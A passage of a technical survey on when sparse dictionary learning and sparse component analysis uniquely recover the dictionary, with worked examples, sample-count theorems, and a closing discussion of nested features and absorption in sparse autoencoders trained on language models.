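The third condition requires d samples per hyperplane because any d − 1 vectors lie on some hyperplane, so only the dth sample is evidence that the hyperplane is real. The source values may be strongly correlated, provided they vary enough to span each hyperplane.

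The matrix identification algorithm first clusters the samples into one group per hyperplane and computes each hyperplane's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Each atom lies on the (K − 1)-choose-(d − 2) hyperplanes that it helps to span, so the algorithm then looks for atoms by searching for directions perpendicular to that many normals.

The source recovery algorithm takes each sample x, finds the hyperplane that contains it, and solves for the d − 1 source values. Almost every x has only one such code, since d = k + 1 is just enough for the almost-every-code result of the previous section. Eqlimi, Makkiabadi and colleagues turned this search into a practical test in *A Novel Underdetermined Source Recovery Algorithm based on k-Sparse Component Analysis*. They place x beside each candidate set of atoms and compute the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting covariance matrix, which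 is zero when x lies in the span of the atoms. The search is slow, but ℓ1 minimisation is an unreliable replacement in small problems. When Georgiev and Cichocki generated random dictionaries of 12 atoms in five dimensions, ℓ1 minimisation often failed to recover a code with only two active sources.

### Four atoms in three dimensions

The atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1) from the previous section meet the first condition. With d = 3 at most two sources may be active, and the six pairs of atoms span six planes. Writing a measurement as (x₁, x₂, x₃), the planes are:

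| Active sources | Plane |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₃ = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | x₂ = 0 |
| 1 and 4 | x₂ + x₃ = 0 |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ = 0 |
| 2 and 4 | x₁ + x₃ = 0 |
| 3 and 4 | x₁ = x₂ |

These planes form 15 pairs, and each pair meets in a line. Each atom lies on three planes, which form three pairs, so the four atoms account for 12 pairs. The other three pairs consist of planes with no atom in common, and they meet along (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). No third plane passes through any of these lines, so the algorithm can reject them as false candidates by counting planes.

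The count works only if the data fill all six planes. Suppose sources 2 and 4 are never active together, so the plane x₁ + x₃ = 0 has no samples of its own. Atoms 2 and 4 now lie on two observed planes each, and so do the false candidates (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Replacing atoms 2 and 4 with these candidates gives a different dictionary that also fits every sample with at most two active sources. For example, (0, 1, 0) equals (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0), so any sample from sources 1 and 2 is also a combination of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). More samples from the same five planes would not help. Samples in which source 2 or source 4 is active alone would favour the true dictionary, but only under a criterion that rewards using one atom instead of two.

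So this method does not need sources to be independent, but it does need them to co-fire in enough different combinations.

### Nine points with two explanations

When K = d, there are only K hyperplanes, one for each source. Hyperplane j is the span of all the atoms except atom j, so it contains the samples in which source j is zero. The theorem of Georgiev and colleagues then requires K samples on each hyperplane, any K − 1 of them linearly independent. Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, showed that this is not enough to identify the mixing matrix.

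Their counterexample has nine points on three planes in three dimensions, and it is easy to build one with small numbers. Let the true atoms be the three coordinate directions, so that the planes are x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Then choose three other planes, and put one sample on each line where a true plane meets one of the others:

| | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 0 | x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ = 0 |
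|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 3, −2) | (0, 2, −3) |
| x₂ = 0 | (1, 0, −1) | (3, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| x₃ = 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |

The three samples in each row lie on a true plane and no two of them are collinear, so the published conditions hold. But the three samples in each column also lie on one plane, and again no two are collinear. The column planes intersect in pairs along (1, −2, 1), (1, 1, −2) and (−5, 1, 1). With these vectors as atoms, every sample again has exactly two active sources, so the two dictionaries cannot be distinguished from the data. For example, the sample (0, 1, −1) is one third of (1, 1, −2) − (1, −2, 1).

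The same construction works for larger K with k = K − 1. Two random dictionaries have K hyperplanes each, and every hyperplane of one meets every hyperplane of the other in a subspace of dimension K − 2. Placing K − 2 random samples in each of these K² intersections puts K(K − 2) samples on every hyperplane, and both dictionaries fit every sample. For K = 4, this gives 32 samples in total, with eight on each hyperplane.

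If the source values came from a continuous distribution, such data would have probability zero, because three samples from three different planes would have to lie on a fourth plane. The theorem therefore does not hold for every dataset that meets its conditions, but the counterexample does not prevent recovery from random data.

### How many samples a hyperplane needs

Cohen and Gillis repaired the theorem for K = d by raising the number of samples. It also covers K < d, because one can first project the data onto the K-dimensional space they span. The decomposition is unique if every one of the K hyperplanes contains at least

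⌊K(K − 2)/(K − k)⌋ + 1

samples, any K − 1 of which are linearly independent.

The proof is a counting argument. Take n such samples on one true hyperplane H, and suppose another dictionary also gives each of them a k-sparse code. The new code of each sample has at least K − k zeros, so the sample lies on at least K − k of the new dictionary's hyperplanes. If none of those hyperplanes is H, each of them contains at most K − 2 of the samples, because K − 1 of them would span H. There are K new hyperplanes, so adding up the samples on each gives

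n(K − k) ≤ K(K − 2).

If n is larger than this allows, H must be one of the new hyperplanes. The same argument applies to every true hyperplane, so the two dictionaries have the same K hyperplanes. Each atom is the line where K − 1 of them meet, so the atoms are the same too, and they determine the codes because A is invertible.

A sample with K − k silent sources lies on K − k hyperplanes and counts towards all of them. The total can therefore be as low as K/(K − k) times the number per hyperplane, which is of order K³/(K − k)². If a fixed share α of the entries are zero, then K − k = αK and the total is about K/α², which is linear in K:

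| K | k | Share of zeros | Samples per hyperplane | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1% | 9,801 | 980,100 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.5% | 39,601 | 7,920,200 |
| 100 | 90 | 10% | 981 | 9,810 |
| 200 | 180 | 10% | 1,981 | 19,810 |

Doubling K multiplies the total number of samples by about eight when only one source is inactive, but only by two when a tenth of the sources are inactive. Earlier deterministic results required samples in each of the K-choose-k subspaces, and the number of subspaces grows combinatorially.

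But the condition may be impossible to meet for very sparse codes. With K = d = 768 and k = 40, the theorem requires 809 samples on each hyperplane, any 767 of them independent. Each of these samples also lies on at least 727 of the other 767 true hyperplanes, and each of those hyperplanes can hold at most 766 of the samples, so there can be at most 808 samples in total. This conflict does not arise when up to about 60 per cent of the entries are zero, so the theorem is best suited to moderately sparse codes.

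Cohen and Gillis also proved a stronger version that identifies the hyperplanes one after another. For K = 3 and k = 2, the simple version requires four samples on each plane. But once four samples have fixed the first plane, any other dictionary that fits the data must include it, so only the other two planes can differ. Three samples on the second true plane that lie off the first are then enough, because one of the two remaining planes must contain two of these samples and therefore coincide with the second true plane. The third plane requires only two samples. Nine samples split four, three and two therefore determine the dictionary, although nine split evenly may not. For k = K − 1, this version roughly halves the total number of samples required.

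Non-negative codes, which are typical of sparse autoencoders, need fewer samples. In a flat cross-section, the non-negative combinations of three atoms fill a triangle, and samples in which one source is zero lie on its sides. A straight line through three points on the boundary of a triangle runs along one of its sides. Three samples on a plane therefore identify it, as Cohen and Gillis point out. The original requirement is thus correct for K = 3 if the codes are non-negative, but Cohen and Gillis leave the question open for larger K.

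### Searching for the hyperplanes

These theorems show that the solution is unique, but computing it requires finding the hyperplanes. Cohen and Gillis describe an exhaustive search that tests whether sets of samples of the required size lie on one hyperplane. With K = 10 and k = 9, each set would contain 81 samples chosen from at least 810, which gives about 10¹¹³ possible sets.

K-hyperplanes, a method that requires less computation, starts from guessed hyperplanes, assigns each sample to the nearest one, refits the hyperplanes and repeats. According to *Hyperplane clustering via dual principal component pursuit*, it is robust to noise but sensitive to outliers, and it may converge to a local minimum.

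Random sampling avoids the need for good starting guesses. Eqlimi, Makkiabadi and colleagues, in *Underdetermined Blind Identification via k-Sparse Component Analysis*, repeatedly draw k = d − 1 samples, fit a hyperplane through them and count how many other samples lie close to it. If a share ω of the samples lie on a given hyperplane, a draw succeeds with probability ωᵏ, so finding that hyperplane with probability P takes about

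log(1 − P) / log(1 − ωᵏ)

draws. For five atoms in three dimensions there are ten planes. If the samples are spread evenly over them, ω is 0.1 and about 460 draws give a 99 per cent chance of finding a particular plane. For 20 atoms in ten dimensions there are 167,960 hyperplanes, and the same calculation gives about 5 × 10⁴⁷ draws.

In a noiseless test with five atoms, three dimensions and 2,000 samples, their algorithm took a tenth of a second, and the atoms' angular errors totaled about 0.00001 degrees. Two older algorithms took several seconds and had total errors of 0.01 and 0.2 degrees. The team also added small Gaussian noise to the inactive sources, because real sources are seldom exactly zero. The errors grew with the noise and the number of atoms, but the estimated directions stayed accurate in these small problems. The team calls the approach impractical for large problems.

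The Hough transform, originally a method for detecting lines and other shapes in images, searches all hyperplanes at once. *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform* (Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki, 2004) describes each hyperplane by the d − 1 angles of its normal and divides the range of each angle into bins. Each sample adds one vote to every bin whose hyperplane passes through that sample. In three dimensions, the votes of one sample trace a curve across a two-dimensional grid, and the curves of samples on the same plane cross at the point representing that plane. The bins with the most votes give the hyperplanes.

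They tested this on four sources in three dimensions, the same size as the worked example, with 1,000 samples and at most two sources active:

| Data | Bins per angle | Error in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 360 | 0.04 |
| 1% Gaussian noise | 180 | 0.12 |
| 80% of samples replaced by outliers | not stated | 0.04 |

Outliers had little effect because their curves crossed at scattered points, while the curves from the remaining sparse samples still met at six. Noise had a larger effect because the curves from a single plane no longer crossed at exactly the same point. Theis and colleagues used wider bins to group these votes again, but this made the estimated normal less precise. If the bins are too wide, neighbouring planes merge. The average quality of the recovered sources fell from about 37 to 20 decibels.

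The running time grows linearly with the number of samples, but the grid has one axis for every angle. With 360 bins per angle, the grid has about 130,000 cells in three dimensions and about 10²³ in ten.

### Relaxing the conditions

Some later work reduced the number of hyperplanes the search needs. Eqlimi and Makkiabadi, in *An Efficient K-SCA Based Unerdetermined Channel Identification Algorithm for Online Applications*, propose an atom as soon as d detected hyperplanes meet along one line, even if other hyperplanes containing that line have not been found. In noiseless simulations with two active sources, three dimensions and five atoms, their total angular error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ radians, compared with 0.65 for K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning algorithm that alternates between estimating the codes and updating the atoms. K-SVD did better when k was far below d, a case for which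 the hyperplane method was not designed.

Cohen and Gillis suggest that four well-chosen planes would be enough for four atoms in three dimensions if each atom lay on two of them. The worked example contradicts this, because its data filled five planes and every atom lay on at least two, yet two dictionaries fitted equally well. Even if we know that each atom lies where two planes meet, we cannot tell from that alone which intersections are atoms.

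Other work relaxed the assumptions about the sources and the mixing. *Estimating the mixing matrix in Sparse Component Analysis (SCA)* clusters the data into k-dimensional subspaces and does not need to know the number of sources in advance. *Postnonlinear overcomplete blind source separation using sparse sources* allows an unknown one-dimensional function to distort each coordinate of As, and relies on sparsity instead of independence.

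Even with these changes, the original conditions remain impractical for a language model. In the running example, with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, there are about 10⁸⁵⁶ hyperplanes. A sample with 40 active sources lies on every hyperplane whose 767 atoms include those 40, or about three in every 10³⁰ hyperplanes. Placing 768 samples on each hyperplane would therefore take at least 2 × 10³² samples. Clustering the data by their 40-dimensional subspaces would reduce the number of clusters to 3 × 10⁹⁶, which is still far too many unless a much smaller selection of supports can identify the atoms.

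## How many samples and which supports make an overcomplete dictionary unique

A dictionary can be the only one that fits the data even if we can't list the subspaces that contain the samples. Three theorems give conditions for uniqueness in the overcomplete case without assuming independent sources. The earliest requires all K-choose-k supports to occur in the data, while the latest requires at most K supports but an enormous number of samples on each.

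Below, a rival is any dictionary of K atoms that also gives every sample a k-sparse code.

### Samples from every support

The earliest of the three theorems is by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. Its conditions are:

- The spark of A is greater than 2k.
- Every set of k sources is the support of at least k + 1 samples, and any k + 1 samples with the same support span k dimensions.
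- Any k + 1 samples that do not all have the same support span k + 1 dimensions.

Each support needs one more sample than its dimension, for the same reason that each hyperplane did in the previous section. The last condition, called non-degeneracy, rules out subspaces that hold k + 1 samples by accident.

The dictionary A is then unique by a counting argument. Suppose each support has exactly k + 1 samples. By non-degeneracy, no k-dimensional subspace contains more than k + 1 samples, and any that contains k + 1 must be spanned by k atoms of A. Another dictionary that fits the samples also has only K-choose-k supports for the (k + 1)·(K-choose-k) samples, so each of its subspaces must contain exactly k + 1. It therefore has the same subspaces as A, and their intersections determine the atoms.

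Cohen and Gillis object that assuming non-degeneracy comes close to assuming uniqueness, because it rules out the accidental subspaces that an alternative dictionary would need. Their counterexample with nine points on three planes relied on such subspaces. The original theorem also establishes uniqueness only among dictionaries and codes that meet the same conditions as the true ones.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed that if the spark of A is greater than 2k and each support has k + 1 samples with random source values, A is identifiable with probability 1, with no conditions on the alternative dictionary. They draw the values independently from a uniform distribution. But their proof uses only the fact that a nonzero polynomial is almost never zero at a random point, so the result holds for any values with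 a joint density, even strongly correlated ones.

They also consider supports drawn at random, and state that an average of (k + 1)/β draws per support is enough to succeed with probability 1 − β. This can be too few, because they assume that every way of dividing the samples among the supports is equally likely, which is not true of independent draws. In the running example, with K = 4,096 and k = 40, the formula gives 82 draws per support for β = 0.5, but it takes an average of about 222 per support to draw every support even once.

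### A guarantee without non-degeneracy

Hillar and Sommer's main theorem covers all data, including the unlucky cases. It keeps the spark condition but replaces non-degeneracy with a requirement for more samples. Each support must have k·(K-choose-k) samples, any k of which are linearly independent.

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. A rival dictionary represents each sample from a support S using one of its K-choose-k supports, so at least k samples from S share a rival support. Those k samples span the whole subspace of S. The subspace of the shared rival support contains them and has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal.

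Once every true subspace matches one from a rival dictionary, intersecting these subspaces isolates the atoms. If two supports share k − 1 sources, their subspaces intersect in the span of the corresponding k − 1 atoms. Hillar and Sommer repeat this step with ever smaller sets until only single atoms are left.

The only condition the theorem places on the source values is linear independence. Hillar and Sommer construct suitable codes by choosing a different nonzero number γ for each sample and giving the active sources the values γ, γ², …, γᵏ. Any k of these codes are linearly independent. The dictionary is therefore identifiable even though the value of one active source determines all the others. The same codes work for every dictionary with spark greater than 2k.

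### Supports that single out each atom

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) removed the need for samples from every support. Its theorem applies to a chosen collection of supports with k sources each. The collection has the singleton intersection property if the supports containing each source have only that source in common. Equivalently, for any two sources i and j, some support contains i but not j.

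The conditions are:

- The collection has the singleton intersection property, and every source belongs to the same number r of supports.
- For any two supports in the collection, the atoms in their union are linearly independent.
- Each support in the collection has more than (k − 1)·(K-choose-k) samples, any k of them linearly independent.

Cyclic intervals are one such collection. With the K sources arranged in a circle, each run of k neighbours is a support, which gives K supports. Each source belongs to k of these supports, and no other source is in all k of them, so the singleton intersection property holds.

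When K = k², a square grid needs fewer supports. The rows and columns of a three-by-three grid of nine sources give six supports of three sources each, out of 84 possible. Source 5, in the centre, is in the row {4, 5, 6} and the column {2, 5, 8}, which share only that source. With 4,096 sources and k = 64, the grid has 128 supports.

*A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems* (Garfinkle, 2020) leaves open, for general K and k, the smallest number of supports of size k that can satisfy the singleton intersection property while including each of K sources equally often. For K = 4,096 and k = 40, the smallest number is 512. If each source belongs to r supports, there are 4,096r/40 supports, which is a whole number only when r is a multiple of five, so r must be at least five. A collection of 512 supports can be built by arranging them in a circle and assigning each source to five of them.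 Rotating eight patterns of five positions, none a rotation of another, through all 512 positions gives 4,096 different sets of five, one for each source. Every support then contains 40 sources, and no two sources belong to the same five supports, so the singleton intersection property holds.

### Why the intersections are enough

Five atoms in four dimensions illustrate the proof: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Any four are linearly independent. Let k = 2 and the supports be the five neighbouring pairs in a circle: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 1}. The theorem requires 11 samples for each pair, or 55 in total.

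The pigeonhole argument still applies. A rival dictionary has ten pairs of columns, so at least two of the 11 samples on each plane use the same pair, and that pair must span the plane. The rival dictionary therefore reproduces all five planes.

Two planes that share a source meet along that source's atom, while two that share none, such as those of {1, 2} and {3, 4}, meet only at zero because their four atoms are independent. No line lies on three of the planes, so each rival atom can help span at most two. Each of the five planes needs two rival atoms, which makes ten counting repeats. There are only five rival atoms, so each must help span exactly two planes. Each rival atom therefore lies on the line where two planes meet, which is the line of a true atom.

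The general proof has the same form. No source belongs to more than r of the chosen supports, so a rival atom can help span at most r of the matched subspaces. Counting places shows that it must help span exactly r. Those r subspaces are the ones whose supports contain a particular source, and by the singleton intersection property they intersect only along that source's atom.

### When A fails the spark condition

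The condition on A now concerns only the chosen supports, so some dictionaries with a low spark are identifiable. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions: the five coordinate directions and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). The sixth atom is the sum of atoms 1, 3 and 5, so the spark is 4 and the spark condition for k = 2 fails.

The theorem also applies when the supports are the six neighbouring pairs in a circle, because the only dependent set, {1, 3, 5, 6}, is not the union of any two of them. Sixteen samples on each pair then identify the dictionary.

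However, knowing the dictionary does not determine every code. Subtracting atom 5 from atom 6 gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), which is also the sum of atoms 1 and 3, so a sample at that point has two 2-sparse codes. Only the code on atoms 5 and 6 uses neighbouring sources, so someone who knew the possible supports could still choose correctly.

### Noise

In 2009, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad still listed the uniqueness and stability of learned dictionaries as an open question, although two of them had helped prove the 2006 theorem for noiseless data. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the guarantee to noise. If a second dictionary with sparse codes reproduces every noiseless sample As to within a small enough ε, then each atom of the true dictionary A is within Cε of one of its atoms, after reordering and rescaling. If A also satisfies the spark condition and ε is below a second threshold, the error in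 the codes is also roughly proportional to ε.

The constant C depends on the dictionary, the supports and the codes. It is large when the chosen subspaces meet at small angles, because a slight tilt of one subspace then moves the intersection a long way. Garfinkle computed the angle-dependent part of C for small random dictionaries, with grid supports and four atoms for every three dimensions. The values became more concentrated as K grew, and Garfinkle concludes that this part is probably reasonable in general.

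But C also grows when some k samples on a support are nearly dependent, and the theorem assumes so many samples that this is unavoidable. In the running example, each chosen support has about 1.2 × 10⁹⁸ samples in a 40-dimensional subspace. If they all have length 1, at least two of them must be within 0.0071 of each other. For cyclic intervals and atoms of length 1, this makes C more than 50,000. The theorem then allows ε to be at most about 0.0014 per cent of a sample's length, so its guarantee of proportional error covers almost no noise at this size.

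### Too many atoms

In practice, K is unknown. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that, under their conditions, no dictionary with fewer than K atoms fits the data, so K is the smallest size that works. They also allow the learned dictionary to have K′ atoms, where K′ is larger than K, provided that K′(r − 1) is less than Kr and the sample count uses K′ in place of K. At least

K − (r − 1)(K′ − K)

of the true atoms must then appear in it.

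In the five-atom example, a learned dictionary with six atoms can replace atom 2 with two new atoms, one anywhere on the plane of {1, 2} and the other anywhere on the plane of {2, 3}. All the samples still have 2-sparse codes, but only four of the five true atoms remain, exactly the number that the formula guarantees for r = 2.

The guarantee is stronger when each source belongs to few supports. If a learned dictionary in the running example has ten extra atoms, it is guaranteed to recover at least 3,706 of the 4,096 true atoms with cyclic intervals (r = 40), and at least 4,056 with the 512-support collection (r = 5). With cyclic intervals, 106 extra atoms are enough that no true atom is guaranteed to be recovered.

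So far, each learned code has had at most k active sources. Garfinkle and Hillar also consider minimising the total number of nonzero entries over all samples, which allows individual codes to have more than k. The minimum total cannot exceed that of the true codes, so any codes with more than k nonzero entries must be offset by codes with fewer than k. Few samples can have these shorter codes, because k independent samples do not fit in a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. With enough extra data, more than (k − 1)·(K-choose-k) samples on each support still have k-sparse codes, and the earlier proof applies to those.

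### The counts for 4,096 atoms

K-choose-k is about 3.2 × 10⁹⁶ in the running example. The table compares the three theorems there and in the five-atom example.

| Theorem | Supports that need samples | Samples on each | Total for K = 5, k = 2 | Total for K = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | K-choose-k | k + 1 | 30 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer | K-choose-k | k·(K-choose-k) | 200 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
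| Garfinkle and Hillar, cyclic intervals | K | (k − 1)·(K-choose-k) + 1 | 55 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

With 512 supports instead of 4,096, the last total falls to 6 × 10¹⁰⁰. This is still more than the theorem of Aharon and colleagues requires, even though that theorem uses every support. Garfinkle and Hillar reduced the number of supports by a factor of more than 10⁹², but they take more samples on each support to guard against accidental subspaces, which Aharon and colleagues assume do not occur.

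For fixed k, all of these totals are polynomial in K, and Garfinkle and Hillar call that amount of data practical. But the degree is at least k, so for k = 40 no dataset could be nearly large enough.

### Which requirements are necessary

Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient, and leave the necessary ones open. One part of the support condition is easily shown to be necessary, however. Suppose source j is active in every sample in which source i is active. For any number c,

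sᵢaᵢ + sⱼaⱼ = sᵢ(aᵢ + c·aⱼ) + (sⱼ − c·sᵢ)aⱼ.

If source i is never active without source j, replacing atom aᵢ with aᵢ + c·aⱼ fits the same data without activating any additional source. Since c can take any value, infinitely many dictionaries fit the data, and more samples with the same supports would not rule them out. A unique dictionary therefore requires that, for every ordered pair of sources, the first is sometimes active without the second. This is the singleton intersection property for all the supports in the data. A nested pair of features violates it, because the child is never active without its parent.

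The singleton intersection property does not by itself make the dictionary unique. In the earlier example with four atoms in three dimensions, samples filled five of the six planes and two dictionaries fitted equally well. The five supports have the property, but the planes of {1, 2} and {3, 4} meet along a line that contains no atom, because four atoms cannot be linearly independent in three dimensions. The condition on pairs of supports rules out such intersections. That condition is not necessary, though, since enough samples on all six planes would identify the same four atoms.

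The requirement that all sources belong to the same number of supports comes at least partly from the method of proof. It is unnecessary for k = 2, because a rival dictionary that lacks a true atom must have a separate new atom on each plane that contains the missing one. The singleton intersection property guarantees at least two such planes, so the rival would need more than K atoms. For larger k, Garfinkle shows that a weaker version of the argument still recovers some of the atoms when sources belong to different numbers of supports.

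How many samples each support needs is harder to judge. The pigeonhole step allows for a rival dictionary that spreads the samples from one support S over all of its own supports, with k − 1 samples on each. No rival can do this if the data span more than k + 1 dimensions. Each subspace spanned by k rival atoms would share k − 1 dimensions with the subspace of S, leaving at most one direction outside the subspace of S. Since this would hold for every set of k rival atoms, all K atoms would lie in a space of k + 1 dimensions and could not fit the rest of the data. The pigeonhole count is therefore higher than necessary, but this argument does not show by how much.

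Garfinkle tried to reduce the number of samples required by accepting a small chance of failure. He calculated how often k samples from a support would share a rival support if all ways of distributing them were equally likely. In small cases, a fraction of the original number was almost always enough. However, a rival chosen to fit the data may distribute the samples differently, and in the running example the same calculation still gives about 10⁹⁴ samples for each support.

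Counting unknowns gives a lower limit. The directions of K atoms in d dimensions have K(d − 1) free parameters. A sample with a known support must lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which imposes d − k conditions on the atoms. If there are fewer than

K(d − 1)/(d − k)

samples, a generic dataset therefore leaves a continuous family of rivals. For d = 768 the limit is 4,316 samples. Every source must also be active at least once. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) observes that with random supports this takes on the order of (ln K)/p samples, where p is the probability that a given source is active. For p = 40/4,096 that is about 850.

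For the running example, the known necessary number of samples is thus in the thousands, while the smallest number these theorems prove sufficient is about 10⁹⁸. Experiments suggest that the number actually needed is closer to the lower figure. Hillar and Sommer describe one in which a random matrix compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images to half as many measurements. Sparse coding of the compressed patches gave atoms that looked like noise. But correlating the learned codes with the original patches revealed the same localised, oriented wave patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images, so compression had preserved the codes. Hillar and Sommer report that with moderate compression, learning seems to need less data than their theorems require.

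Far fewer samples can also provably be enough when the dictionary is complete (K = d). Cohen and Gillis's bound is polynomial when the codes are moderately sparse, and *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* gives a bound of order K log K for random supports. It remains open whether a similar number is enough for every overcomplete dictionary and dataset that meets the support condition. Garfinkle considers it possible that a guarantee with certainty needs exponentially many samples.

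## Which kinds of dependence prevent recovery

The uniqueness theorems for overcomplete dictionaries require variety both in the combinations of sources that are active and in the values those sources take, but they do not require the sources to be independent. With unlimited clean data, a dependence between sources prevents recovery only if it removes one of these two kinds of variety.

### Variety in supports and in values

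In Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, variety in supports means the singleton intersection property: for any two sources i and j, some sample activates i but not j. Variety in values means that any k samples with the same support have linearly independent codes. Work on other models has reached nearly the same two conditions, stated as probabilities.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) studies many prediction tasks that share one set of features, each using only a few. On a fixed set of inputs, a task's labels are a weighted sum of the features' values, so each feature's values act as an atom and the task's weights as a sparse code. The paper's support condition requires that, for each feature, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others, which is equivalent to the singleton intersection property. Its value condition requires that,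 among tasks with the same support, no fixed linear relation between the weights holds with positive probability. Weights with a joint density meet this condition. Weights distributed uniformly on a sphere also meet it, even though the size of each weight is then determined by the others. The condition fails if several weights take only finitely many values, or if the weights are Gaussian with a singular covariance matrix.

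Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on images of simple 3D shapes. It recovered strongly correlated features, while ICA did much worse. In this experiment, correlated features correspond to atoms that are far from orthogonal, and the codes were task weights drawn at random, so the results show little about dependence between codes.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes similar assumptions about SAE codes. For every source, two independently drawn samples must have a positive probability of sharing that source and no other. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) applies the same idea to the supports of tasks. Nelson and colleagues say their assumption rules out atoms that always co-occur, but it also rules out nested features, because two samples that share a child feature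 also share its parent feature.

### Sorting the forms of dependence

The table applies both conditions to common forms of dependence, assuming that the data are otherwise rich enough for the theorems.

| Dependence between two sources | Variety in supports | Variety in values | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their values are correlated but still vary freely | Holds | Holds | Both atoms |
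| They never co-fire | Holds | Holds | Both atoms |
| They usually co-fire, but each sometimes fires without the other | Holds | Holds | Both atoms |
| One fires only with the other | Fails for the child | Holds | The parent's atom, and the child's up to a multiple of the parent's |
| They always co-fire | Fails for both | Holds | The plane of the two atoms |
| They always co-fire in a fixed ratio | Fails for both | Fails | One weighted sum of the two atoms |

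Correlation between values prevents recovery only when it is perfect, but weaker correlation still increases the number of samples needed. If two values have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their variance in the least variable direction is 0.01, compared with 1 if they were uncorrelated. With small noise, it then takes roughly 100 times as many samples to locate the plane equally well.

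Features for French and German never fire together, but each fires with many other features, and those samples identify its atom. The missing combination matters only when other subspaces can intersect along a direction that is not an atom, as in the earlier example with four atoms in three dimensions.

Frequent co-firing does not prevent recovery in principle either. In the earlier example with firing rate p = 0.05, ICA failed once the two sources co-fired more than a third of the time. Even if they co-fire 98 per cent of the time, each fires without the other in 0.1 per cent of samples, and enough data will contain such samples. Both sources must sometimes fire without the other, because if only one does, the pair is nested.

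Recovery does not always require the active features' values to vary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Every active feature had magnitude 1, so each support produced a single point. When the features fired independently, the SAE still recovered all four, presumably because many samples had just one active feature and so equaled that feature's atom.

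### Nested features

Let p be a parent and c a child that fires only when p does. The identity from the previous section then reads, for every number t,

s_p a_p + s_c a_c = (s_p − t s_c) a_p + s_c (a_c + t a_p).

The data therefore determine the child's atom only up to adding a multiple t of the parent's atom. Adding this multiple changes the parent's value from s_p to s_p − t s_c. When the values vary continuously, the new value is zero with probability zero, so the original and altered dictionaries give almost every sample the same support.

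The parent's atom is still recoverable if the parent also fires alone. It is also recoverable if the parent has two children that fire separately, because the plane of the parent and one child meets the plane of the parent and the other along a_p. The child's code s_c is the same for every t, which leaves only the child's atom and the parent's code unknown. In a deeper hierarchy, each ancestor adds its own free multiple, so the atom of a feature with four ancestors has four undetermined numbers.

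A source that is active in every sample is a parent of all the others, so every other atom can be recovered only up to an added multiple of that source's atom. This ambiguity disappears if the source is constant and the model represents it with a bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, because a bias cannot vary between samples to offset changes to the other atoms.

Non-negative codes limit t only from above. The parent's new value cannot be negative, so t can be at most the smallest ratio s_p/s_c among samples in which the child fires. With a_p = (1, 0) and a_c = (0, 1), the samples (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 1) have ratios 0.5, 1 and 3, so t can be at most 0.5. Any negative t is allowed, since it only increases the parent's values.

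*Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (Gillis, 2012) derives the same upper limit when the dictionary and the codes are both non-negative, and shows that the factorisation is not unique if one source's support contains another's. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) traces the ambiguity to the factor with the larger support, which here is the parent's code. In this non-negative setting, t also has a lower limit, because a_c + t a_p must stay non-negative. That lower limit does not apply to feature directions in a transformer, because their entries can have either sign.

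If the parent is sometimes very weak compared with the child, the smallest ratio is close to zero and non-negativity excludes almost every positive t. Excluding negative t requires another assumption. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that dependent bounded variables can be identifiable if any two of them can take every combination of their individual values. A negative t rules out some combinations, because a large value of the child would then force a large value of the parent. Requiring the learned codes to allow every combination could therefore separate a nested pair, but only if the true parent's strength can take its full range of values whatever the child's strength is.

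### Absorption

For nested features, the true dictionary does not even give the sparsest code. In the example above, setting t = 0.5 turns the sample (1, 2) into 2 × (0.5, 1), which uses only the child's atom. Any t equal to an observed ratio s_p/s_c removes a nonzero entry from the code. With continuous values this removes only one entry in the whole dataset, but if parent and child always fire in a fixed ratio, s_p = ρs_c, then t = ρ removes an entry every time the child fires. The child's atom becomes a_c + ρa_p, and the parent's latent (its entry in the learned code) is zero whenever the child fires, which is known as absorption.

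Chanin and colleagues found and named this phenomenon in SAEs trained on language models. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent fired on words starting with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its atom included part of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, ablating the latent no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

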